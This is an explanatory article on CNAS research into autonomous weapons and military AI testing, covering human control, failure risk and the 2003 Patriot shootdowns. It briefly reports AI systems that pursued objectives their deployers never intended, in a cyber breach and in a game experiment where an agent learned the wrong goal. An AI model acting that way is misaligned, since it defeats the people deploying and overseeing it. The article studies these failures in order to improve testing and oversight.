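# CNAS on testing military AI and on autonomy in weapons

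## What is CNAS, and what does it study about military AI?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that studies US defense and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in February 2007. According to the profile *Center for a New American Security* (2015), its leaders, scholars and interns have held posts at the State Department, the White House, Congress and the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). CNAS has 45 to 50 full-time employees across seven research programs, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

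Since 2015 CNAS has published papers on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense issued its policy on them, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Much of CNAS's work concerns problems that the directive leaves to engineers and commanders: how such weapons fail, what a human supervisor can do about it, and what kind of testing would justify trusting them. More recently, some CNAS authors have asked the same questions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

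CNAS takes no institutional positions. Its publications reflect only their authors' views, and those authors do not all lean the same way on military AI. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, wrote for CNAS in 2017 that 35 years of experience with one automated weapon had made him less optimistic about such systems. Paul Scharre, now the center's executive vice president, wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon needs to adopt AI faster, though he also wanted its methods for establishing trust in AI to catch up.

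### Who pays

CNAS takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. It lists its donors each year and accepts gifts only on the written condition that it controls the content. Two foundations paid for most of its work on autonomy and testing. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supported the Ethical Autonomy Project of 2015 to 2017. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on the risks of advanced AI, supported a later project, described in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*. That project covers catastrophic AI failures, government control of computing power, and Chinese and Russian decisions about military AI. One part deals only with how the Pentagon tests AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and CNAS thanks it under the new name in a 2026 paper.

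Critics doubt that the written conditions settle the matter. Responsible Statecraft (2021), the magazine of a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, reviewed past CNAS publications and called the line between the center's positions and its donors' interests "murky", a word it borrowed from Flournoy. It complained that the center's interventionist outlook often suits companies that want federal contracts. This criticism applies less to the papers on autonomous weapons. A foundation that sells no weapons paid for the early ones, and their main message is caution about a product that contractors might well like to build. The criticism applies better to the view that the United States should lead in military AI, which most of these authors assume and seldom argue for. Open Philanthropy is not neutral either, since the project it paid for matches its own concern with AI risk.

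CNAS's close ties to the Pentagon do not guarantee the department's favor. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups and their funding, reports in its profile *Center for a New American Security* that the department announced in 2026 that it would bar service members from certain graduate programs and fellowships at several institutions, including CNAS.

### The authors, and their part in the policy

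Paul Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before working in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, according to his CNAS biography. TIME reports that he left for CNAS in 2013 and that his interest in the subject began on a day when soldiers sent a small robot to defuse a bomb. His book *Army of None* (2018) made him one of the best-known writers on autonomous weapons.

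Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS when he and Scharre wrote its first papers on the subject in 2015. He joined the Pentagon in April 2022, according to *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, another Washington think tank. DefenseScoop reported in 2022 that his team was preparing to update the directive, starting with its outdated review processes and with AI initiatives that had not existed in 2012. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Horowitz said one aim of the new text was clearer language, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive in the same way. He has since left government and works at the University of Pennsylvania and the Council on Foreign Relations.

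Some of the people who analyze the policy in these papers therefore also wrote or revised it. The man who led the drafting and the man whose office led the revision co-wrote the basic CNAS papers on autonomy between those two events. Their accounts are good evidence of the directive's intended meaning but weaker evidence of whether it works, because people are not the best judges of their own rules.

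Hawley, who had no part in drafting the directive, is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He began working on the Patriot air defense system in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. CNAS lists Josh Wallin as a former software engineer and a former fellow on the Pentagon's Joint Staff. He now works in CNAS's Defense Program on testing AI systems whose failure could kill people.

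### What they have published

The first papers dealt with definitions. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, observed that campaigners were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons before anyone had agreed on how to define them. A month later Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, identified three requirements behind a phrase that campaigners and diplomats were using at the United Nations. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's makers must also have designed and tested it, and the military must have trained its operators, so that people actually control it. Testing was therefore part of CNAS's account of human control from the start. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous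 Weapons and Operational Risk*, set aside law and ethics to examine how such weapons could fail, and argued that testing reduces the danger without removing it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, provided a case history of the Patriot air and missile defense system.

CNAS published less on autonomy after that. CNAS (2021) published seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions by Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017, and Scharre wrote a commentary on the revised directive in 2023. Testing became more prominent with Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, which CNAS (2025) presented as a way for the Pentagon to test more quickly and iteratively. His next report, from CNAS (2025), covered autonomous systems that must work together. Pilots can rely on intuition, training and a radio, but engineers must program the coordination between autonomous machines in advance, even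 when different companies build them.

In 2026 CNAS turned toward general-purpose AI. Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) responds to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Off Target* (2026), by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, treats alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives their makers intend, as a problem for military buyers and testers. A July piece from CNAS (2026) discusses a cyber breach in which AI systems pursued their objectives in ways their deployers never intended. The newest report, Wallin and Carlton Haelig's *Behind the Front Line* (2026), considers where the Pentagon could soon use agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

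| Date | Author | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Scharre and Horowitz | *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* | What autonomy means and which weapons already have it |
| March 2015 | Horowitz and Scharre | *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* | What it takes for people to control a weapon |
| February 2016 | Scharre | *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* | How autonomous weapons could fail |
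| January 2017 | Hawley | *Patriot Wars* | Lessons from an automated air defense system |
| April 2021 | Work | *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* | Responsible use in combat |
| 2023 | Scharre | *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* | The revised directive |
| March 2025 | Wallin | *Safe and Effective* | Pentagon testing of AI and autonomous systems |
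| May 2025 | Wallin | *Lessons in Learning* | Autonomous systems that must work together |
| March 2026 | Scharre | *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* | Human control and the Anthropic dispute |
| March 2026 | Withers, Kim and Chiu | *Off Target* | Alignment as a national security problem |
| September 2026 | Wallin and Haelig | *Behind the Front Line* | Agentic AI in the Pentagon |

### Three degrees of human control

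Scharre and Horowitz write that autonomy, in its simplest form, is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Arguments go wrong because people also use the word to mean how complex a machine is or how serious its task is. A toaster and a land mine are about equally simple, and both work without further human input once a person has set them, but the land mine kills people. It makes little sense to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car steers itself, for example, but its passenger still chooses the destination.

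Scharre distinguishes three relationships between person and machine for any given task. In *semi-autonomous* operation, the machine does something, then stops and waits for approval. For example, a navigation app may propose a faster route but change course only when the driver accepts it. Engineers say the human is "in the loop". In *supervised autonomous* operation, the machine continues unless somebody intervenes, as cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes. The human is then "on the loop". In *fully autonomous* operation, the person cannot intervene at all. Scharre's example is a household thermostat when the family is away. If it fails and the pipes freeze, the family won't find out until they come home.

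Existing weapons already cover much of this range. Hawley describes two modes of the Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A single switch changes the mode. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that have defensive systems with a supervised mode like the Patriot's automatic one, mostly to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond. In 2015, only a few weapons chose their own targets with nobody able to intervene.

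The directive classifies weapons a little differently, by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A guided bomb that steers itself onto a bridge is semi-autonomous because a person chose the bridge, even though nobody can approve the bomb's movements on the way down. A weapon that selects targets itself is autonomous. If an operator can watch it and stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is a supervised autonomous weapon, a subgroup of autonomous weapons.

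No classification has settled the dispute over definitions. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, which Horowitz and his former Pentagon colleague Lauren Kahn published with the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, argues that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, because autonomy lies on a spectrum and depends partly on how people choose to use the weapon. They note that diplomats in Geneva, after a decade of talks, had only recently agreed on how to characterize autonomous weapons and had still not defined them. The three degrees are still useful because they are based on whether a person can stop the machine, which a tester can check.

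### Testing, verification and validation

Militaries use "testing and evaluation" to mean measuring how a system performs and judging whether that is good enough. They divide the work into stages. *Developmental testing* checks the design while engineers can still change it cheaply. *Operational testing* puts the system in the hands of ordinary users under realistic conditions. Similarly, a carmaker's engineers first measure braking distance on a closed track, and only later let ordinary drivers take the car out in the rain.

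In its annual report for fiscal year 2015, the Department of Defense's operational test office, which oversees realistic testing independently of the programs that build the weapons, wrote that operational testing, the second stage, had again found problems that earlier testing missed. The office pointed out that these problems would otherwise be found in combat. The Pentagon now has separate advice on the earlier stage for autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers continuous testing, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a system fail) and runtime assurance (checks that monitor the system while it runs). Its stated purpose is to prepare such systems for operational testing.

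Two more terms are common in this literature, and even engineers confuse them. *Verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* means checking whether it does the job people need it to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction in its guidance on *Test and Evaluation*, where testers verify that a product attains its performance specifications and validate that it is effective and suitable in operation. Suppose a thermostat's specification requires it to turn on the heat below 65 degrees. If it does so every time, it passes verification. If an installer then mounts it above the oven, the bedrooms stay cold, and the heating system as a whole fails validation even though the thermostat has no fault. Verification and validation are meant to provide *assurance*, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave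 as intended in a stated use.

### Software that learns

For most of the history of weapons testing, testers worked with software that people had written by hand. If a programmer writes a thermostat rule about 65 degrees, anyone can check it by reading that line. Real programs have millions of lines and contain errors that are hard to find, but in principle an engineer can follow the logic from input to output. Withers, Kim and Chiu judge that testing, verification and validation have worked reasonably well for such software.

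Machine learning produces software without anyone writing its rules. Engineers choose a general structure, usually a neural network, and a training process adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match a large set of examples or earn a high score. The largest networks contain trillions of these numbers. An engineer can inspect them all and still not know what the system will do in a situation its training did not include.

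One experiment with a simple game shows what can go wrong. Researchers trained an AI agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right end. The agent got the coin every time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, because in the training levels that always led to the coin. A tester who used only levels like the training ones would have given the agent a perfect score, and could not have found the mistake in any line of code.

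Systems with hand-written rules also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Hawley and his colleagues called the Patriot's automatic mode "brittle" around the time the Army fielded it in 1984, because its engagement rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. But those rules were explicit, and an engineer could ask the contractor where they came from. When Hawley asked, he learned that the contractor had adapted them from Safeguard, an earlier system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. An engineer who wants to know where a trained network's behavior came from has to work it out from the training data and tests.

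## Why did CNAS warn that testing cannot remove the risk of autonomous weapons?

In his 2016 report on operational risk, Scharre argued that testers can make failures of autonomous weapons rarer but will always miss some, and that militaries should plan for those. He assumed, in the weapon's favor, that it works under most conditions and that commanders can use it lawfully in at least some places, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians. He then compared it with a semi-autonomous weapon doing the same job, asking how bad the consequences could be when each failed.

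### Losing control of a weapon

According to Scharre, people who cannot watch a machine all the time control it by predicting what it will do where they use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, and by correcting it when it does something else. They lose control when the machine stops doing what they intended. This can happen because a part breaks, or because the machine follows its instructions exactly in a situation its programmers did not foresee.

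Risk then has two parts, the probability of losing control and the consequences. The directive that Scharre helped to draft addresses both. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, quotes the directive's aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on something the operators did not mean to attack.

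Testing mostly reduces the probability of failure, because engineers fix the faults that testers find and operators learn where not to use the weapon. To describe the consequences, Scharre introduced *damage potential*, the amount of damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A faulty self-driving car is more dangerous than a faulty toaster, and more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also depends on how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it and, for a weapon, on firing speed, ammunition and range.

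Scharre gave no formula, but a hypothetical example shows how these factors combine. A launcher carries 16 missiles, fires one every 10 seconds, and has begun to mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones, with plenty of friendly aircraft in range. If a person must approve each shot, and approves one wrong target before noticing the error and refusing the rest, the launcher makes 1 wrong engagement. If it fires by itself and a supervisor takes 60 seconds to stop it, it makes 6. If nobody can stop it, it makes 16.

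| Human control over the invented launcher | Wrong engagements by one launcher | By fifty launchers with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot and catches the error after the first | 1 | 50 |
| A supervisor stops the launcher after 60 seconds | 6 | 300 |
| Nobody can stop it | 16 | 800 |

Every row has the same flaw and differs only in the time to correction. Supervision is also less useful when the weapon fires faster. This launcher fires its last missile after two and a half minutes, so a supervisor who needs three minutes cannot stop any of them. If it fired every three seconds, even the supervisor who needs 60 seconds would be too late. Scharre made the same point about self-driving cars: a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger at highway speed only "the illusion of control".

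He compared four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical, which could all use the same seeker and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only if the operator fires it at a known or likely radar. If its software fails, it can hit a wrong target only if one is in its field of view during those minutes. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Like the HARM, it destroys only one target, but it has many more chances to find a wrong one, and its operators may be unable to call it back.

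The hypothetical weapons are reusable drones. One radios a person for approval of each target, which keeps its damage potential close to the HARM's. The other needs no approval and might stay up for 8 to 24 hours, striking repeatedly until it ran out of missiles. Scharre saw a further danger in the second drone. Because it can return, commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it then attacked a real enemy radar, it could start a war even though its software had worked correctly.

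### Why testers miss failures

Part of the problem is the size of the software. Scharre cited an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines, and whole teams of engineers worked through them.

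Parts that work well separately can also fail together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and thirty have more than a billion. A system's surroundings add still more combinations. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers certainly knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

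Neural networks make failures harder to predict. Scharre described an experiment on networks that generally identified objects as well as people do. They also labeled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. People misidentify things too, but not in this way, so an operator has little hope of guessing where such errors will occur. He thought it was a mistake to call complex systems simply unpredictable, because they may behave predictably and safely nearly all the time, even though nobody can say exactly where the safe conditions end.

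Scharre used the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain how small failures become disasters. Perrow used the term *normal accident* for a failure that is to be expected sooner or later in a complex, *tightly coupled* system. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with no time for anyone to intervene. In such a system, parts with no obvious connection also interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

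The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that had been left closed blocked their water. A repair tag hid the control panel light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but the core kept producing heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed, then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. The automatic safeguards had all responded within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open.

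Each of these faults was simple and preventable, but nobody foresaw their combination. The delay matters just as much for Scharre's argument, because trained operators were at their posts and free to intervene, yet needed more than two hours to understand what to correct. Complexity therefore weakens both kinds of control by making failures harder to predict and slower to stop.

A weapon with a very low failure rate can still attack friendly forces many times if it encounters them often enough. Scharre imagined a weapon that tests had verified to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. Officials told of the 1 in 10,000 figure might reasonably call the weapon safe. But when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At 1 in 10,000, two million encounters would lead to 200 attacks on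 friendly forces.

Officials may not know the rate, either. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's internal estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

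Even if accidents are inevitable, they may be rare. Any failure with a fixed chance above zero will happen eventually, whether it occurs once in a thousand years of war or every week. Other scholars of accidents think disciplined organizations can keep the rate very low. Scharre's evidence also comes mostly from reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, since hardly any autonomous weapons existed for him to study. To justify special caution, he also had to show that a rare failure of an autonomous weapon would be unusually bad, and he had two reasons for thinking so.

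### Enemies and identical copies

Everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon, as Scharre pointed out, has an enemy. The enemy may break into the weapon's software, send it false signals, or learn its habits and trick it into a mistake. A fault that appears once in 10,000 trials will stay rare in use if dangerous conditions arise only by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can create those conditions on purpose, as often as he likes.

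Opposing machines can also trigger each other unintentionally. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Federal regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. Other firms' fast trading programs reacted and drove prices down further. Some dispute this account, and the Justice Department later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Whatever the cause, competitors do not show each other their algorithms, so no firm could have tested its program against all the others. Armies will not share theirs either. Stock exchanges now halt trading when a price falls too fast, and they did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No one could call such a halt in a war, and Scharre warned of a "flash war" that moves too fast for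 people to control.

Each of these failures is more dangerous because weapons of the same type run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. Scharre called the worst outcome *mass fratricide*, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. People make terrible mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

A shared flaw matters even if the machine errs no more often than a person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of fifty human crews has a 1 percent chance of making a certain mistake, independently of the others. Fifty automatic launchers share a program that has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that causes the same mistake in all of them. The average number of failures is one half in both cases, so a tester who compares only average error rates will see no difference. But the chance that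 all fifty fail together is 1 percent for the launchers and 0.01 to the fiftieth power, or effectively zero, for the crews. Real crews are less independent than this, because they share training and habits. The Army's investigation of one Patriot shootdown in 2003 criticized a whole community for trusting its system too readily. Shared habits narrow the gap, but fifty crews still won't behave as identically as fifty launchers running the same program.

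### Scharre's remedy

Militaries can still limit the harm from each failure that testing misses. Scharre proposed keeping a person in the decision to attack and automating much of the rest. He called this "centaur warfighting", after a form of chess in which people and computers play on the same team.

A person who fires a weapon today may operate it, judge whether the attack is right, and act as a *fail-safe*, ready to stop the attack if something goes wrong. An American F-15E crew did all three jobs over Serbia in April 1999. The weapons officer was using a bomb's camera to steer it toward a suspected radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture grew clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Software can do the steering, perhaps better than a person, but Scharre thought the other two jobs were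 much harder to automate.

His model is C-RAM, a system that protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its software prevents the gun from firing into the sky around friendly aircraft. A person then confirms each target. In Perrow's terms, that person loosens the coupling, much as a trading halt does, because one mistaken engagement no longer leads straight to the next.

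This arrangement needs communications, which an enemy will try to jam. Scharre suggested that people in nearby vehicles could approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming. Designers would also have to decide beforehand what a weapon does when it loses contact. It could attack only targets that a person had already approved, which he called failing safe. It could also defend itself, which he called failing dangerous, or attack new targets that it found, which he called failing deadly. He saw some use for limited self-defense but was unsure that militaries needed autonomous weapons for offense. He wanted a high bar of military necessity for them rather than a ban.

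### Does the human check work?

The remedy depends on a person noticing the error in time. The most dramatic example in its favor is Stanislav Petrov, though his is a single case and is famous because it ended well. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a new warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre wrote that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

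Scharre's own footnotes weaken his argument. He wrote that human-computer teams may play the best chess, but that in games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to grow as computers improved, until people might add nothing however much time they had. He compared fast chess to defense against a mass of incoming missiles. He also conceded that the pressures that lead militaries to automate a weapon could make it hard for a person to act as a fail-safe. A human fail-safe therefore works worst in the fast engagements where militaries have the most reason to want autonomy.

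Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research agreed in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that accidents are inevitable, but doubted that human-machine teams alone could prevent them. Automation changes a person's work and can make it harder. People who only monitor a machine lose track of what it is doing, and then have to understand it quickly when it surprises them. A human safeguard is also another part of the system, with its own unexpected interactions. The researchers feared that operators would become scapegoats for machines they could not reasonably understand. Scharre attended the expert meeting that informed the paper, and the researchers shared most of his premises.

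CNA (2018), a research organization unrelated to CNAS that has long analyzed US military operations, examined attacks in which people had decided to fire. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked daily for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for people improving a fighting position, and thought one had a weapon on her back. The soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent.

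One of the Iraqi cases illustrates damage potential. At Nasiriyah in March 2003, American A-10 aircraft attacked a company of Marines at least eight times after the people directing them had said that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge. About 20 minutes passed before anybody suspected the mistake, and at least 10 Marines died. A pilot was in the loop on every pass. The figure of 1 in the top row of the table above assumes that the person catches the error after one shot, but here the error went uncaught through at least eight attacks.

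CNA concluded that human control at the moment of firing is too narrow a safeguard, and recommended a "safety net" across the whole process of planning and choosing targets. After 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation, and planned so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. It caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA later listed 565 "risk elements", phrased as questions for the people who buy and command autonomous systems.

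These records show that people make mistakes, but not that a machine would make fewer. CNA counted what went wrong but had no comparable count of the times people correctly held their fire, and no autonomous weapon took part in the operations for comparison. CNA recommended making that comparison, and suggested that if autonomous weapons cause fewer unintended engagements than other weapons, using them might even count as a precaution under the law of war.

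Larry Lewis, who wrote that study, then rated several common fears about military AI as low risks in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). These were that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that they leave nobody accountable, and that they cannot tell fighters from civilians. His main reasons were that existing AI does narrow tasks and that any weapon operates inside a larger system of plans, rules and commanders. He compared the public debate to safety at BP, whose chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon disaster. Lewis did not list mass failure of identical weapons among these low risks. He and Scharre agree on two dangers that Lewis considered neglected, the lack of a human operator who can override a system and the use of test methods that suit only software with fixed rules.

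Scharre's most important concession was that autonomous systems may well perform better than people in ordinary conditions. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) acknowledged that opponents of a ban can use that prospect as an argument. Suppose that the fifty invented launchers would make 10 wrong engagements in a war if people approved every shot. Without people they would make only 2, but with some chance of the shared failure that leads to 800 more. If that chance is 1 percent, the average is 2 + 0.01 × 800 = 10, the same as with people. If it is lower, the automatic launchers make fewer wrong engagements on average.

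Nobody knows how to measure that chance beforehand, and estimates within NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. The average also leaves out how many mistakes happen at once, and an army might survive 10 scattered mistakes but lose a war through 800 in under three minutes. Scharre's case for keeping a person in the loop is therefore strongest for large fleets of identical weapons with many missiles and a long reach. It is much weaker for weapons that each carry one small warhead and fly for a few minutes, unless commanders launch thousands of them at once.

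## What do the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about human supervision?

Scharre proposes having a person who can stop the weapon in time when it fails in ways that testing missed. US Army Patriot crews had that job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Within two weeks, their missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators, with people at the controls both times.

The Patriots did their main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Crews engaged all nine, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but those shootdowns made up two of the system's 11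 engagements.

### The Tornado

Early on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

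The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several causes coincided. The Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew, and its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, so a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the Patriot's identification query, had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and knew little about other air traffic.

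The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

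A person therefore did decide to fire, based on evidence from the machine. The crew could have caught the error only with information from another source, which the battery had almost no access to.

### The F/A-18

Commanders reacted by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, attributes the false report to radar interference. By his account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but he did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic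 mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile killed White. Hawley thinks its seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to his aircraft instead.

Central Command's investigators gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They found that two batteries and the headquarters had each mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. Central Command punished nobody, but an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the director had acted as the Army trained him.

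The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but the added check failed in both. In Hawley's version, the operator misunderstood what the switch would do. In Central Command's version, three posts agreed, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because the two batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* draws on his own work with the system, research into automation, and the Army Research Laboratory's assessment after the shootdowns. It is one insider's account and reflects well on him, but he had put his warning in writing before the shootdowns. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991 they needed it, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Despite reports of near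 misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the automation. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. A senior member of the 2003 investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley's own claim is more modest. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a machine, but not how many or when.

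His first finding concerns vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the problem in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Watching a screen for a rare event is tiring, and people do it badly. When the event comes, the crew has to scramble to catch up with a machine it has only been monitoring.

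Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, further weakens human supervision. Patriot crews had good reason to trust the system because it was usually right, and the Army encouraged the habit. After 1991 the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training. The remaining training was mostly rote drills, which made the operators brittle in the same way as the software. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

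A legal requirement for human control did not prevent the shootdowns. Bode and Watts (2021) note in *Meaning-less Human Control* that since 1987 US law has allowed missile defenses to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley thinks the requirement had little effect on how the military developed or used such systems, because officials considered it met if "a warm body" sat at the console.

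He does not oppose automation. A large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, and operators who trust the machine too little can also do harm. His recommendations concern the conditions for using it:

- Users should accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience when to trust it.
- Crews should train on hard cases that build real expertise.
- Developers should try designs out with skilled operators early, while they can still change them.

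Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes similar advice from the laboratory's team after 2003. The team wanted the Army to redesign the automation to give operators effective control, and to reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs.

### Whether the Army acted

The Army acted on part of this. It accepted that the Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, and trained operators to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. The Air Force, which controls Patriot engagements, went further during the war and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. They fired no more missiles in that campaign. This rule would have been dangerous if more ballistic missiles had come, because there is often no time to ask permission.

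According to Hawley, training was still not much longer by 2017, and routine personnel moves still took soldiers out of the job before they mastered it. The Army had not adopted the new training approaches that specialists recommended. During operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events departed from the script.

### Three explanations

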